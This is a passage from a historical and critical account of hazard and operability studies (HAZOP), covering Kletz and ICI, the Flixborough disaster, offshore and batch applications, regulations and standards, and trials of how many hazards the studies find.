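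Kletz offered a two-part form for minor changes. In the first part, people underlined everything the proposal would alter, from flow and temperature to maintenance procedures and ladders. The second part was a checklist of eighteen questions, such as whether the change could affect a trip or an alarm. He warned that the checklist alone could become a perfunctory series of ticks. He wanted two or three people to complete the form together, because he thought much of the value of an operability study came from "the conflict of minds". Before starting, they had to ask whether the change was necessary, whether it was worth the cost, and what else they could do instead. These questions closely resemble those of critical examination.

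Later in 1976 Kletz answered people who asked whether a simple or repeated project really needed an operability study. He wrote that the question made him shudder, and described a study leader's visit to one of ICI's overseas companies. The design team there doubted that it needed a study because its plant was so similar to an existing one, but it agreed to a trial on a single line, which carried feed from the storage tank to the plant. The trial revealed twelve points that the designers had overlooked.

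- If the pump stopped, liquid could flow backwards through the kick-back line, which returns some of the pump's output. The non-return valve was in the wrong place to prevent this.
- Liquid could also flow backwards through a line meant only for start-up, which perhaps needed a non-return valve of its own.
- A flow controller could replace a fixed restriction in the kick-back line and save power.
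- The designers had made no provision for slip-plates, so maintenance staff could not use them to isolate the pumps.

The company then agreed to a full study. Kletz was arguing a case, so he may well have picked a striking example, and he did not say how serious the other eight points were. Still, the trial is better evidence than a general testimonial, because it changed the minds of designers who had doubted they needed a study. The third point concerns running costs, but the fourth could have mattered a great deal, because the 1967 fire started at a pump that nobody had isolated with slip-plates.

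### The 1983 book and the name "HAZOP"

After he retired, Kletz became a consultant, an author and a visiting professor at Loughborough University. In 1983 the Institution of Chemical Engineers published his book *HAZOP & HAZAN*, subtitled *Notes on the Identification and Assessment of Hazards*. Rausand calls it the first main textbook on the subject, although an industry guide had appeared in 1977. Kletz (1997) returned to the history of the method in *Hazop* and discussed its future use on computer-controlled plants.

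Some accounts also describe the 1983 book as the first formal publication to use the name "HAZOP". The abbreviation may be older, since it appears in brackets after "operability studies" in the online copy of the January 1976 newsletter on plant modifications. The online copies are not the original pages, but Kletz (2008), in *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?*, says that the typists who prepared them did not change the wording, apart from adding a few cross-references.

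This is not quite right, since the archive contains two slightly different versions of the first newsletter. The separate copy mentions a pipe branch covered in "lagging", while the reprint in the hundredth issue has "insulation". Somebody must have changed the text, and may have added "HAZOP" to the 1976 newsletter too. Even if the word is original, a company newsletter is arguably not a formal publication, so the claim about the book could still be true.

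### Avoiding hazards instead of controlling them

Kletz came to believe that avoiding a hazard was better than analysing and controlling it. In June 1977 he wrote in ICI's hundredth newsletter that he would like people to think more about this. Plants that used safer materials, or smaller quantities of dangerous ones, would need less protective equipment.

The following year he summed up the idea in an article called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Flavell-While writes that the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, a British chemical works, prompted the article, because the plant's inefficient process had required it to hold a large quantity of hazardous chemicals. Kletz called the approach inherent safety and later set out four principles. The last column of the table gives invented examples of them for the plant that mixes A and B.

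| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intensification | Use small amounts of hazardous material | Use a much smaller reactor |
| Substitution | Use a less hazardous material | Make C by a route that does not need B |
| Attenuation | Use the material in a less hazardous form or under less hazardous conditions | Dilute B with a harmless liquid |
| Limitation of effects | Change the design or conditions of use to limit the results of a failure, instead of adding protective equipment | Put the reactor well away from the control room |

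Hazan helped lead Kletz to this view, according to the SaRS tribute, which a long-standing ICI colleague co-wrote. When he and his colleagues applied hazan to finished designs, they had to add a lot of protective equipment to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If they applied it to preliminary designs, they could avoid much of this equipment and perhaps save money.

HAZOP has a similar limitation because teams usually meet too late to question the design itself. Inherent safety revived the search for alternatives that had been central to critical examination.

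Kletz wanted to keep HAZOP because even an inherently safer plant can depart from its design intent. In *Making Safety 2nd-Nature*, Kletz (1998) distinguished the techniques by purpose: quantitative risk assessment for deciding priorities, HAZOP and audits for identifying problems, and inherently safer design for avoiding hazards.

Kletz had much more difficulty persuading people to adopt inherent safety than HAZOP or hazan. According to Flavell-While, he explained that most designers were confident they could control hazards and had given little thought to keeping smaller stocks. In 1984 a disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed some 2,000 people by her count. Kletz doubted that those concerned had ever heard of inherent safety, although engineers had been discussing it for years. Afterwards, Union Carbide and other companies greatly reduced their stocks of toxic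 intermediates.

### ICI's fatal accident rate

Flavell-While measures Kletz's legacy by the fall in ICI's fatal accident rate during his fourteen years as safety adviser, from 7 deaths per 100 million working hours in 1968 to 2.5 in 1982. Process accidents accounted for 4 of the original 7 and almost none of the final 2.5. Kletz gives slightly different dates for the process figures and adds a figure for 1960. All the rates are five-year moving averages, and the table's figures for other accidents are the total rate minus the process rate.

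| Deaths per 100 million working hours | 1960 | 1968–69 | About 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process accidents | 1.4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Other accidents | Not given | 3 | About 2.3 |
| All accidents | Not given | 7 | 2.5 |

Kletz knew how easily small numbers can mislead. In the hundredth newsletter he told of a manager whose works had six lost-time accidents in each of two successive years. By starting the year in February instead of January, the manager turned this into a fall from eight to four.

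The fall in process deaths is too large to dismiss in that way. If the figures cover all 120,000 of ICI's employees in Britain, each working about 2,000 hours a year, a rate of 4 means roughly ten deaths a year and a rate of 0.2 means one every two years. ICI created Kletz's post after an unusually bad period, so some improvement was likely anyway, but the rate ended far below its 1960 level.

The numbers do not show how much of the improvement came from HAZOP, although Flavell-While comments that they speak for themselves. ICI introduced many other safety measures in the same years. After the 1967 fire, it required staff to isolate equipment with slip-plates and locked valves before maintenance. Two auditors in Kletz's group watched people prepare equipment and test every trip and alarm. His division also began inspecting vents, installed gas detectors and tightened its control of modifications.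 Kletz noted in 1977 that ICI had more professionally qualified people working on safety and that the government's factory inspectors had become more influential. Staff had probably also learned to run the large new plants better.

The timing also calls for caution, because Kletz described operability studies as a method for new plants, and they would have done little at first for the many plants already running in 1968. The accident figures cover all of ICI, while his responsibility covered one division. He and Flavell-While do not compare divisions that used HAZOP heavily with those that did not, and they give no rates for similar companies over the same period.

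Kletz says the rate stayed low for several years after 1982. ICI then sold its large bulk-chemical plants to many different owners, which made it impossible to follow the figures further. Looking back in 2006, he thought the crucial factor in the improvement was ICI's unwritten policy of picking what it thought were the right people and leaving them free to decide how to do the job. He did not name HAZOP or any other technique as the crucial factor.

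## From company practice to international standard, 1974 onwards

### Lawley's olefine plant

ICI had been running operability studies for years before Bert Lawley, the study leader in Kletz's group, published the first full account of one in April 1974. His article, *Operability Studies and Hazard Analysis*, appeared in the American journal *Chemical Engineering Progress*. In *Investigation of Near-Miss Events in the Process Industries Using Hazard Analysis Methods*, Faidi (1989) still called Lawley's version the most widely known.

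Lawley's example is a proposed plant for dimerising an olefine, which means joining the molecules of a light, flammable hydrocarbon in pairs. A pump moves the feed from an intermediate storage tank through about half a mile of pipe to a buffer and settling tank near the reaction section. The feed contains a little water, which harms the catalyst. The water sinks into a sump in the settling tank, and an operator drains it by hand from time to time. An automatic valve on the line keeps the level in the tank steady.

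The table gives four of the deviations that Lawley lists for this line, the first with two of its causes.

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow | The storage tank runs out of feed | The reaction section loses its feed, and polymer forms in a heat exchanger | Ensure good communication with the storage operator; fit a low-level alarm on the settling tank |
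| No | No flow | The line breaks | The same, and hydrocarbon escapes beside a public road | Same alarm; patrol and inspect the line regularly |
| More | Higher pressure | Sun or fire heats liquid trapped between closed valves | The line breaks or a joint leaks | Fit a relief valve for thermal expansion |
| Less | Lower temperature | Winter weather | The water sump and its drain line freeze | Insulate the sump; heat the drain line with steam |
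| Part of | Too much water in the feed | High water level in the storage tank | The sump fills faster, and water is more likely to reach the catalyst | Drain the storage tank more often; fit a high-water alarm on the sump |

The low-level alarm deals with most causes of "no flow", so a hurried team might have stopped after the first and missed the danger in the second row. If the line broke, the alarm would alert an operator that the feed had stopped arriving, but hydrocarbon would go on collecting beside the road. The third row covers a line that is full but has nothing moving in it, a condition that a description of normal running would leave out. Lawley also considered maintenance. Staff could not have drained the line completely, so he listed a drain at its lowest point and a connection for flushing it with nitrogen.

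The second half of Lawley's title refers to hazan, which people evidently confused with hazop. ICI issued IChemE's *Safety Newsletter No.96* in about February 1977 and used one item to ask readers whether they understood the difference between "an operability study (or Hazop) and a hazard analysis".

### Flixborough

On 1 June 1974, within weeks of Lawley's article, an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in eastern England and killed 28 people. *Flixborough* (Turney, 2014) reviews the findings of the official Court of Inquiry. The plant reacted cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, with air in a row of six large reactors. The liquid was at 155°C, well above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure in the reactors stopped it from boiling.

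At the end of March, staff found a crack 1.8 metres long in reactor 5. The managers decided to remove the reactor and connect reactor 4 to reactor 6 with a temporary pipe. Flexible metal bellows, 70 centimetres across, joined the reactors and allowed for expansion with heat. The new pipe had to fit between two of them. Staff made the pipe on site without engineering drawings, calculations or a pressure test, and supported it on scaffolding. Because its two ends were at different heights, the pressure inside tended to turn the pipe and push the bellows sideways, a force they were not designed to take.

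The pipe held for two months. Then, as staff restarted the plant after repairing a leak, it folded up and released many tons of boiling cyclohexane. The vapour exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT, killed all 18 people in the control room building and damaged about 2,000 buildings outside the works. The explosion also destroyed the office block, which was empty that Saturday.

A HAZOP team would have found the temporary pipe easy to start on, because it was a single short node with a simple intent. A team that asked about "less flow" would soon have considered a leak, and the temperature and pressure made the consequences of a leak clear enough. The cause of a leak would have been harder to find, because a piping and instrumentation diagram shows what connects to what but does not normally show the heights of a pipe's two ends or how it is supported. On the diagram, the temporary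 pipe would have been an ordinary line between reactors 4 and 6. Crawley warns that HAZOP will not necessarily reveal badly specified hardware, and he recommends a separate FMEA for critical equipment.

The site also had nobody who could supply the missing knowledge. Its works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left and nobody had replaced him, and an electrical engineer was co-ordinating maintenance. The Court found that the senior staff, who were chemical engineers, could not have recognised the problem, let alone solved it. At the meeting that approved the pipe, nobody realised that its ends were at different levels. If the same people had gone through the guide words, they might well have recorded "leak", decided that a new steel pipe was unlikely to leak, and moved on.

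On the other hand, a study would have been useful mainly because of what the site would have had to do before the first meeting. A properly run study needs a design description and somebody to speak for the designer. Nypro had neither, and a competent leader would have refused to start without them. The managers could then have turned to the National Coal Board, a part-owner of the company, which had agreed to provide mechanical engineers when needed but had never been asked for them.

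Turney goes further and concludes that formal review of changes "would almost certainly have prevented the disaster". But he is referring to both a system that requires a thorough hazard and operability study of every change and the Court's recommendation that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant. The recommendation by itself would have required calculations for the bellows. Neither measure would necessarily have dealt with the other five reactors, which the company restarted without finding out why reactor 5 had cracked. The Court thought that a crack of that size could itself have led to a disaster as bad as the explosion.

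### Courses and the 1977 guide

HAZOP was already a well-established part of designing new plants at ICI by 1974, as Turney notes, so the Flixborough disaster did not prompt its invention, but it did give other companies a reason to adopt it. Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* dates the method's wider use in the chemical industry to the period after the disaster. Faidi writes more generally that Flixborough and an earlier accident at Feyzin, in France, gave loss prevention as a whole a much-needed boost.

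In 1974, the Institution of Chemical Engineers included the method in a week-long safety course at Teesside Polytechnic, near ICI's plants in north-east England. The course filled up, as did those of the next few years. The Institution also launched the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, whose first issue called for thorough hazard and operability studies of all plant designs, minor modifications and changes to operating procedures. Kletz asked for less in 1976, when he offered his two-part form as a substitute for a full study of small changes. Faidi reports that by the late 1970s several universities were running regular courses in hazard analysis.

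In 1977 the Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, published *A Guide to Hazard and Operability Studies* with ICI, which gave people who could not attend a course something to work from. Rausand lists it as the first guide to the method. According to Lihou, it drew on a report by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI's Pharmaceuticals Division. Crawley names Knowlton, Shipley and Lawley as the people who did most to develop HAZOP after its first trial.

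The guide's origin is a little surprising, because HAZOP developed in a division that ran large continuous plants, whereas drug makers mostly work in batches. *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, IChemE's history of process safety in Australia, records that the Pharmaceuticals Division was adapting the method to batch processes in the mid-1970s. The guide could therefore draw on experience of batch work from the start, but many later teams still treated every plant as continuous.

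### HAZOP as the third of six studies

Inside ICI, HAZOP was one stage of a six-stage hazard study. IChemE credits the study to the Mond Division, where David Lowe was Kletz's counterpart. Crawley's teaching notes, *Identification of Hazards*, date it to about 1970 and describe the stages as follows:

| Study | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concept, well before the company approves the project | Find problems serious enough to stop the project |
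| 2 | Early engineering design, before approval | Assess the major hazards and design the main safety features |
| 3 | Detailed design, before the design is frozen | Check by HAZOP and other studies that the plant will start, run and stop safely and efficiently |
| 4 | Construction | Check that the builders have followed the design |
| 5 | Just before start-up | Check that instructions, training, trips and safety equipment are ready |
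| 6 | After about a year of operation | Learn what went well or badly and update the design guides |

Practitioners later added a study 0, which looks for an inherently safer process at the research stage, and a study 7, on how to demolish the plant. Crawley also recommends repeating all or part of study 3 after some years, to deal with creeping change.

The order matters because changes become more expensive as a project goes on, and a HAZOP team reviews a nearly finished design. Crawley therefore calls HAZOP an audit and says a team should record a problem and move on without trying to solve it. Typically only about 20% of the points a team raises need action, and some of those become notes in the operating instructions.

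He complains that many project managers still expect the HAZOP to solve problems they should have dealt with in the earlier studies. The six stages partly answer the objection that HAZOP does not question the design itself, since other studies are supposed to have done so already. That answer does not apply to a company that adopts HAZOP without the rest of the programme. The 1977 guide made it easy to adopt HAZOP this way, because it gave outsiders a method for HAZOP, the third study.

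ICI used all six studies to co-ordinate its own engineers with contractors and equipment suppliers on big projects. Lihou found three enough for smaller projects and companies: a conceptual HAZOP, the usual HAZOP of the piping and instrumentation diagram, and a "task HAZOP" of the work that people would do on the plant.

### What the first Australian studies cost

ICI Australia began using HAZOP in 1976 at Villawood, near Sydney, before the guide was published. It was building a plant to make part of a drug to treat parasitic worms in livestock. The old process used ethylene imine, which causes cancer in humans, and the new one replaced it with a safer material. Bill Mant, a chemical engineer, led the team through the method using notes that Kletz had sent round the company.

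The plant's superintendent recalls that the study took two days a week for nine months, or nearly 80 days of meetings. If the four main members attended throughout, that was about 300 days of staff time, roughly twice as much as the phenol study took. Crawley's later rule of thumb is two to three hours for each pump, vessel or heat exchanger, including its connections, with no more than six hours of study a day. At that rate, a team could cover at least 160 major items in 80 days. That seems a lot for a three-step process, so the team, which was new to the method, probably worked more slowly or held shorter meetings.

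Volker Maier, the chemist who had developed the process, thought the time was well spent. The company's first plant for this drug had taken more than three months to start up and needed many changes, but the new section "worked well from day one". The comparison overstates the benefit of HAZOP, because the new process was also simpler and the company had already tried it at pilot scale.

A better comparison comes from a polypropylene plant whose design ICI Australia bought in 1977. An ICI team studied the design for about twelve months with staff of C F Braun, the American contractor doing the detailed design. The plant started up without process problems, and its first product met the specification. An unrelated American company bought the same design package at the same time but decided against a HAZOP. ICI's staff later learned that the American company's plant had started 18 months late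 and had great difficulty making a saleable product.

The two companies began with the same design, which is rare in the evidence for HAZOP. But the comparison covers only one pair of plants, and the account comes from the company that did the study. The companies may also have differed in their experience, their contractors or the care they took in other work. Still, if HAZOP explains even a few months of the difference, it was well worth a year of part-time meetings.

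The other early studies helped the method spread. The design of a polyvinyl chloride plant at Laverton, in Victoria, filled more than 100 piping and instrumentation diagrams, and the company used the studies to train a large number of engineers and operators, several of whom later led studies themselves. In 1980 ICI Australia made HAZOP a condition of its contract with Linde, the German firm designing its new olefines plant, so Linde's engineers had to take part whether or not their own company used the method.

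ICI Australia later applied HAZOP to old plants as well. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the company suspended work with its 10,000 litres of methyl isocyanate, the chemical involved, until engineers had completed a full HAZOP and a quantitative risk assessment. Between 1986 and 1988 it reviewed the major-hazard plants it had built before either technique was available.

### Batch plants

A continuous plant should stay in the same condition all day, so a team can examine each line once. *Computer-aided hazard identification of batch operations* explains that a batch plant passes through a series of stages, and that a hazard can arise from a departure from the operating procedure as well as from a change in flow, temperature or pressure.

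Suppose the plant mixing materials A and B worked in batches. An operator fills the reactor with A, slowly adds B, heats the mixture and empties out the product. During three of these four steps, the intent for the line from tank B is "no flow", and any flow may be dangerous. During filling, a leaking valve could let B in before there is enough A to keep the mixture safe. During heating, the same leak could add B to a reactor that is already hot. A team that examined the line only once, with B flowing normally, would probably miss both hazards.

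The node therefore has to be a step of the procedure as well as a piece of equipment. For "add B slowly", the guide word "early" means adding B before A, while "more" could mean adding too much B or adding the right amount too quickly. The team also has to ask what happens if the operator skips the step, repeats it or stops halfway through. This multiplies the work, since a vessel with ten steps may need ten examinations.

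The Institution of Chemical Engineers revised its HAZOP guide for the 2015 edition because of a fatal accident at a batch plant. Operators there followed a written procedure for the order and rate of adding chemicals.

### Offshore platforms and drilling

HAZOP reached the offshore oil and gas industry in the late 1970s. The equipment that separates oil, gas and water on a platform runs continuously, so the method was easy to apply there, but teams again concentrated on steady running. Crawley says the remedy was to talk through the start-up, when flow is low, temperatures change quickly as gas enters or leaves the equipment, and liquid and gas may travel along a pipe together. Team leaders also began to carry written prompts about such conditions.

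Lihou gives an example from the oil-export section of a platform. Two valves stood on the line that filled a pig launcher, the chamber through which operators insert a cleaning device into a pipeline. When the team compared the drawing with the operating instructions, they found that the instructions mentioned only one of them, valve D. The other appeared on the drawing without a letter. The team concluded that staff probably left this second valve open. If somebody then opened D by accident, hot oil could injure a worker and run into the sea.

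Lihou's teams also rated how serious each consequence could be. An event of severity S should happen less often than once in 10<sup>S</sup> years, so each step up the scale makes the target ten times stricter. Lihou wrote a separate scale for each industry.

| Severity | Target: less than once in | Offshore examples | Water supply examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 years | £1 million of damage; 100 barrels of oil in the sea | £10,000 of damage; contaminated reservoir |
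| 3 | 1,000 years | £10 million of damage; one death | £100,000 of damage; widespread acute illness |
| 4 | 10,000 years | £100 million of damage; several deaths | £1 million of damage; one death |

With the scales, a team could do a rough hazan during the HAZOP meeting and see where to ask for a proper calculation. The scales also contain judgements that have little to do with engineering. One employee's death is rated severity 3 offshore and 4 in a waterworks, so the tolerable frequency of such a death is ten times higher offshore. Lihou says the criteria evolved through studies for different clients, but he does not explain this difference.

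Some offshore hazards depend on layout, which a diagram of pipes and valves does not show. For example, a fire in one area may block an escape route or spread to equipment overhead. To find such hazards, engineers developed a "3D HAZOP", which became known as HAZID (hazard identification). The team considers how an event in one place could affect people or equipment in another. HAZID is quicker than HAZOP because the team does not go through every deviation of every line, but it depends more on the leader's experience and the choice of guide words.

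Drilling needed more changes, and adapting the method took some time in the early 1980s. A crew drills, lowers steel casing into the hole, cements it in place and tests it, and each operation has its own hazards. During drilling, pumps circulate a heavy liquid called mud, which cools the drill bit and holds back the oil and gas in the rock. If the pressure in the rock exceeds that of the mud, oil or gas enters the well, which is called a kick. Crawley's list for drilling keeps flow, pressure and temperature and adds density, viscosity, communication and the state of the barriers that keep the well closed. "No flow" of mud could mean a failed pump, which might overheat the bit and start a kick. "Reverse flow" could mean a kick.

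A drilling HAZOP for the Clyde platform in the North Sea in 1984 led to two changes. The first was to the degasser, a vessel that removes gas from returning mud. A column of liquid seals its outlet and stops gas from escaping with the mud. The seal holds only while the pressure from the column exceeds the gas pressure, so doubling its depth doubles the pressure it can resist. The team saw that a large kick could blow the liquid out. The designers then made the seal deeper, using figures that included the rock's likely porosity.

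The second change was to the diverter, which vents gas from shallow pockets before the well is strong enough for the crew to shut it in. The proposed design could send gas in either of two directions. The team used the guide word "as well as" and found that the bends would erode, presumably because the gas would carry solids, and that the arrangement was unreliable. The project replaced it with a single vent line, which Crawley believes was the first in the world. The team only identified the problem at the meeting, and engineers still had to calculate in detail how a mixture of gas and other material would flow.

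Crawley compares Clyde with Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. He writes that the rig's degasser was a standard item with no specific design figures, and that gas blew through the liquid seal into the drilling area. The rig also had a two-way diverter. He argues that the two Clyde changes could have reduced the damage and might have saved the rig. Crawley co-wrote papers on the Clyde diverter and is judging in hindsight, and neither change would have stopped the kick. His point about the degasser is still persuasive, because the Clyde team had described the same failure 26 years earlier.

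### Regulations, guides and a standard

Until the 1990s, companies mostly used HAZOP because they or their customers wanted to. In February 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a rule on process safety management for plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires employers to analyse the hazards of each process and update the analysis at least every five years. The rule lists six methods: HAZOP, what-if analysis (in which a team asks open questions about possible failures), checklists, what-if analysis combined with checklists, FMEA and fault trees. Employers may also use an appropriate equivalent.

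The rule made some form of systematic study compulsory but did not require that it be a HAZOP. The team must include somebody with experience of the particular process and somebody who knows the chosen method. The analysis must also cover previous incidents, human factors and the location of buildings. Eighteen people died in the control room at Flixborough, yet the seven basic guide words do not lead directly to the question of who is in the nearest control room, so a team could complete every guide word for every line and still fall short of the rule.

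HAZOP became part of planning in New South Wales. Mark Tweeddale, ICI Australia's first project safety manager, represented the company at public hearings between 1979 and 1981 on the expansion of its Botany site in Sydney. IChemE says this began ICI's lasting working relationship with the state's planning department. It also says the state government required process safety studies for a gas terminal at Port Botany. IChemE does not say how much ICI's engineers influenced the department's later guidance.

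That guidance includes the NSW Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2011). One chapter covers the written report, which should name the team members, give the guide words and set out the main findings and resulting actions. Officials who were not at the meetings need this information to judge the study. The paper also has a section on alternatives to traditional HAZOP and a sample record sheet for FMEA, so the department, like the American regulator, allows for other methods.

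The International Electrotechnical Commission published an international standard for HAZOP, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised it in 2016. Lawley had written about a line and a tank, but the standard uses the more general terms "parts" and "characteristics", which can also describe a railway signal or a hospital procedure. The standard has no legal force of its own but becomes binding when a regulator refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract, as ICI Australia had done with the HAZOP method in 1980.

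The Institution of Chemical Engineers took a more practical approach in *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice*, which Crawley co-wrote. The guide began with a meeting at Loughborough University in 1998 and drew on companies' answers to a long questionnaire. Crawley and his co-authors spent some 2,000 hours on its three editions.

| Edition | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 2000 | A grid of sensible parameters and guide words, settled before the study; a consistent form of record; defined roles for leader, recorder and team; advice on modifications and periodic reviews |
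| 2008 | A sample of the discussion between a leader and a team; the expanded, eight-part hazard study; a chapter on computer-controlled processes |
| 2015 | Human factors; written procedures; how a process changes with time; "safe holding positions" |

A safe holding position is a stable condition that operators can bring a plant to after something goes wrong, perhaps by shutting down one section while the rest keeps running. Previously, the usual question was whether the plant could stop safely, but completely stopping and restarting a large plant is also hazardous.

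In 2018 Crawley wrote that the authors felt unable to keep the guide up to date. Britain had lost most of the bulk chemical plants for which ICI devised HAZOP, and industries such as water treatment and food processing needed different questions. A food company might ask what happens if food stays "too long" in an oven, and a waterworks might ask how organisms could get past a filter. He thought each industry should develop its own version.

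### Crawley's complaint about rote use

Crawley is an enthusiast for HAZOP, but he thinks its success led many people to use it badly. He recalls that in the 1980s many study leaders had only a few days' exposure to the method. They read out guide words and parameters in a staccato way and added nothing to help the team think. The note-taker sometimes had no technical knowledge and wrote down words without understanding them. Some companies held the meetings but never finished the report or followed up the actions, as if having done a HAZOP were enough.

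Teams also applied every guide word to every parameter, even when the combination made no sense. They became so used to this that somebody often objected when a leader left out a combination for a good reason. The practice used up time and concentration. In Crawley's experience, mental fatigue can overcome a team in less than five minutes, and the leader should then end the session even if the node is unfinished.

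His remedy is to ask about real events rather than announce "no flow". The leader might ask what would happen if a particular pump stopped, then if a certain valve closed, and finally what else could stop the flow. These questions cover the same deviation but give people something to picture. A good leader also notices the slight shake of the head from somebody who disagrees but is reluctant to say so. Leaders should not name the hazards themselves, even ones they have seen before, because the team may lose interest.

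Fewer combinations make for a livelier study, but whoever decides which ones to leave out can get it wrong. In his teaching notes, Crawley warns that "reverse pressure" can happen, though it sounds like nonsense, when operators release the pressure from the side of a heat exchanger that normally has the higher pressure. The pressure on the other side may then crush a tube or force cooling water into equipment that it will corrode. His solution is to settle the grid with the project team beforehand, when people have time to think about the odd cases. That is reasonable, although it moves much of the responsibility from the whole team to the few people who draw up the grid.

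Crawley's account of rote studies is the testimony of one very experienced leader, not a survey of how common they were or are. Lihou, who also led studies for many clients, complained at the time about teams that followed the 1977 guide slavishly. Both men were describing habits that had formed before the American rule of 1992. Untrained leaders and a published procedure that anyone could follow mechanically seem to have been enough to produce these habits, even without a regulation that gave companies a reason to fill in every box for an inspector. Later requirements for full records may have reinforced them, and Crawley still found in 2018 that some people regarded HAZOP as a necessary evil and thought they could overlook its actions afterwards.

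## What the studies find and what they miss

Crawley's complaint about rote studies does not show how much a good team finds. There is little evidence on this for such a widely used method. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, pointed out that critics often had no sound basis for calling safety analyses incomplete, because few people had evaluated the methods scientifically. Most of the available figures come from a few trials in Denmark and Finland in the 1980s.

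### Why the misses are hard to count

Nobody can judge a HAZOP by the fraction of a plant's hazards the team finds, because that would require a complete list of the hazards, which would make the study unnecessary.

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, defined completeness in two ways, as the share of hazard sources that an analysis identifies and as the share of the expected loss that those sources account for. The second measure gives more weight to hazards that are likely or severe. On the plant that mixes A and B, a team that identified the explosion but missed nine small leaks would score 10% on the first measure and perhaps nearly 100% on the second. The figures from the trials are mostly simple counts, so it is hard to tell from them whether teams missed the worst hazards or the mildest.

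Researchers have no complete list of a plant's hazards to check a HAZOP against, so they compare its findings with those of another method, with accident reports from similar plants, or with what happens when the plant runs. Each of these can miss hazards. A second method may overlook the same ones, accident reports cover only what has already gone wrong, and a plant may close before its worst hazard has caused an accident.

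### A distillation unit in Denmark

Taylor and colleagues worked for Risø National Laboratory and Grindsted Products, a Danish chemical company. They applied several methods in turn to a new batch unit that distilled methanol out of an organic product. The main danger was an escape of hot methanol, which could catch fire.

A team of four, including a novice, completed the HAZOP of the unit in one day. The study led to twelve design changes, each taking three or four hours of work to find and settle. The team thought about half of them would have been found at later design stages anyway, but by then they would probably have meant altering the construction or reordering parts.

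The analysts next used action error analysis. They listed the 15 steps of the operating procedure and asked what would happen if the operator did each one too early, too late, for too long, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object or not at all. They also considered what equipment might be in an abnormal state at each step. This produced 23 more changes. Three people then spent 20 minutes using a "hazard tree", a checklist built from some 2,000 accident histories, and found one more hazard.

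| Analyses completed | Share of the hazards that drawings could reveal |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% |
| HAZOP and action error analysis | 99% |
| The same, plus the hazard tree | 99.5% |
| The same, plus the safety officer's checks | 100% |

The total was about 200 hazards. The last row is 100% only because Taylor and colleagues assumed they had found every hazard by then. Checks during commissioning found about twenty more that nobody could have identified from a drawing, which reduced the desk analyses' combined score to about 90%. One was a drain cock whose jet of hot water would have hit the lagging on another pipe and splashed the operator.

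The 35% is low partly because the HAZOP team met before the operating procedures existed, so it had little reason to ask whether a valve might stay open after an earlier step. Action error analysis came after HAZOP and was credited only with the hazards HAZOP had missed, so the table does not show how many it would have found alone. Taylor and colleagues were also assessing methods they had helped to develop, and they did so just after the unit started up, when there had been little time for other hazards to appear.

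They also checked for false alarms and found that about 90% of the hazards they had identified still seemed significant once the unit was complete, so their high total did not come from listing every conceivable problem.

### Finnish trials

Suokas tested HAZOP in three ways for his 1985 doctoral dissertation in Finland, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. He measured reliability by having analysts study the same object independently. He assessed coverage by comparing HAZOP with other methods, counting only the kinds of hazard HAZOP is meant to find, and validity by comparing its findings with actual accidents.

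*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006), a later paper on British defence equipment, gives HAZOP's coverage in Suokas's work as 89% and its validity as 71%. Reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted deviations and the permanent features of a workplace that contribute to accidents. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

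The 89% is consistent with the 35% from Denmark because the two studies counted different hazards. Suokas left out those that HAZOP does not look for, while Taylor and colleagues counted every hazard they could trace on the drawings, many of which arose from operating mistakes. A company that wants to know whether its plant is safe needs a figure like the Danish one, since a hazard outside the method's scope can still kill someone.

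Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the way HAZOP teams search, which he considered more like a set of rules of thumb than an algorithm. The guide words give no method for listing all the causes of a deviation, so two competent teams can produce different lists.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, used a larger set of real events, with 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged whether a plant-wide analysis using HAZOP, action error analysis, FMEA or a method that examines management oversight would have identified each contributing factor beforehand.

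The four methods together would have identified 55% of the factors, including 66% of the physical ones, 49% of the human ones and 33% of those in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misunderstandings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. People who already knew what had happened made these judgements, so hindsight may have made some factors seem easier to foresee than they were, and the true share could be lower.

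### Two teams studying the same equipment

Caseley and colleagues had a rare chance to compare two teams, because Britain's Ministry of Defence was paying two contractors to develop competing designs for the same military land vehicle equipment. Both teams used HAZOP, along with checklists and experience from similar projects. The comparison suggests a way to estimate how many hazards both teams missed.

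Biologists use the same technique, capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half the second group have tags, the first catch probably contained about half the population. For hazards, the formula is:

N = N<sub>1</sub> × N<sub>2</sub> ÷ N<sub>12</sub>

N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of hazards on the two lists, N<sub>12</sub> is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

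| | Halfway through the assessment | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On either list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Share found by each | 49–67% | 85–88% |

By the end, the estimate suggested that the two contractors had together missed about one hazard. Their lists still differed on apparently obvious hazards. For example, one contractor had listed excessive vibration but not poor ventilation, and the other had done the reverse. Some differences came from the designs. The improvement may also be partly due to how the lists were matched, because a different auditor compared them each time and had to decide whether, for example, "human error" and "inadequate training" were the same hazard.

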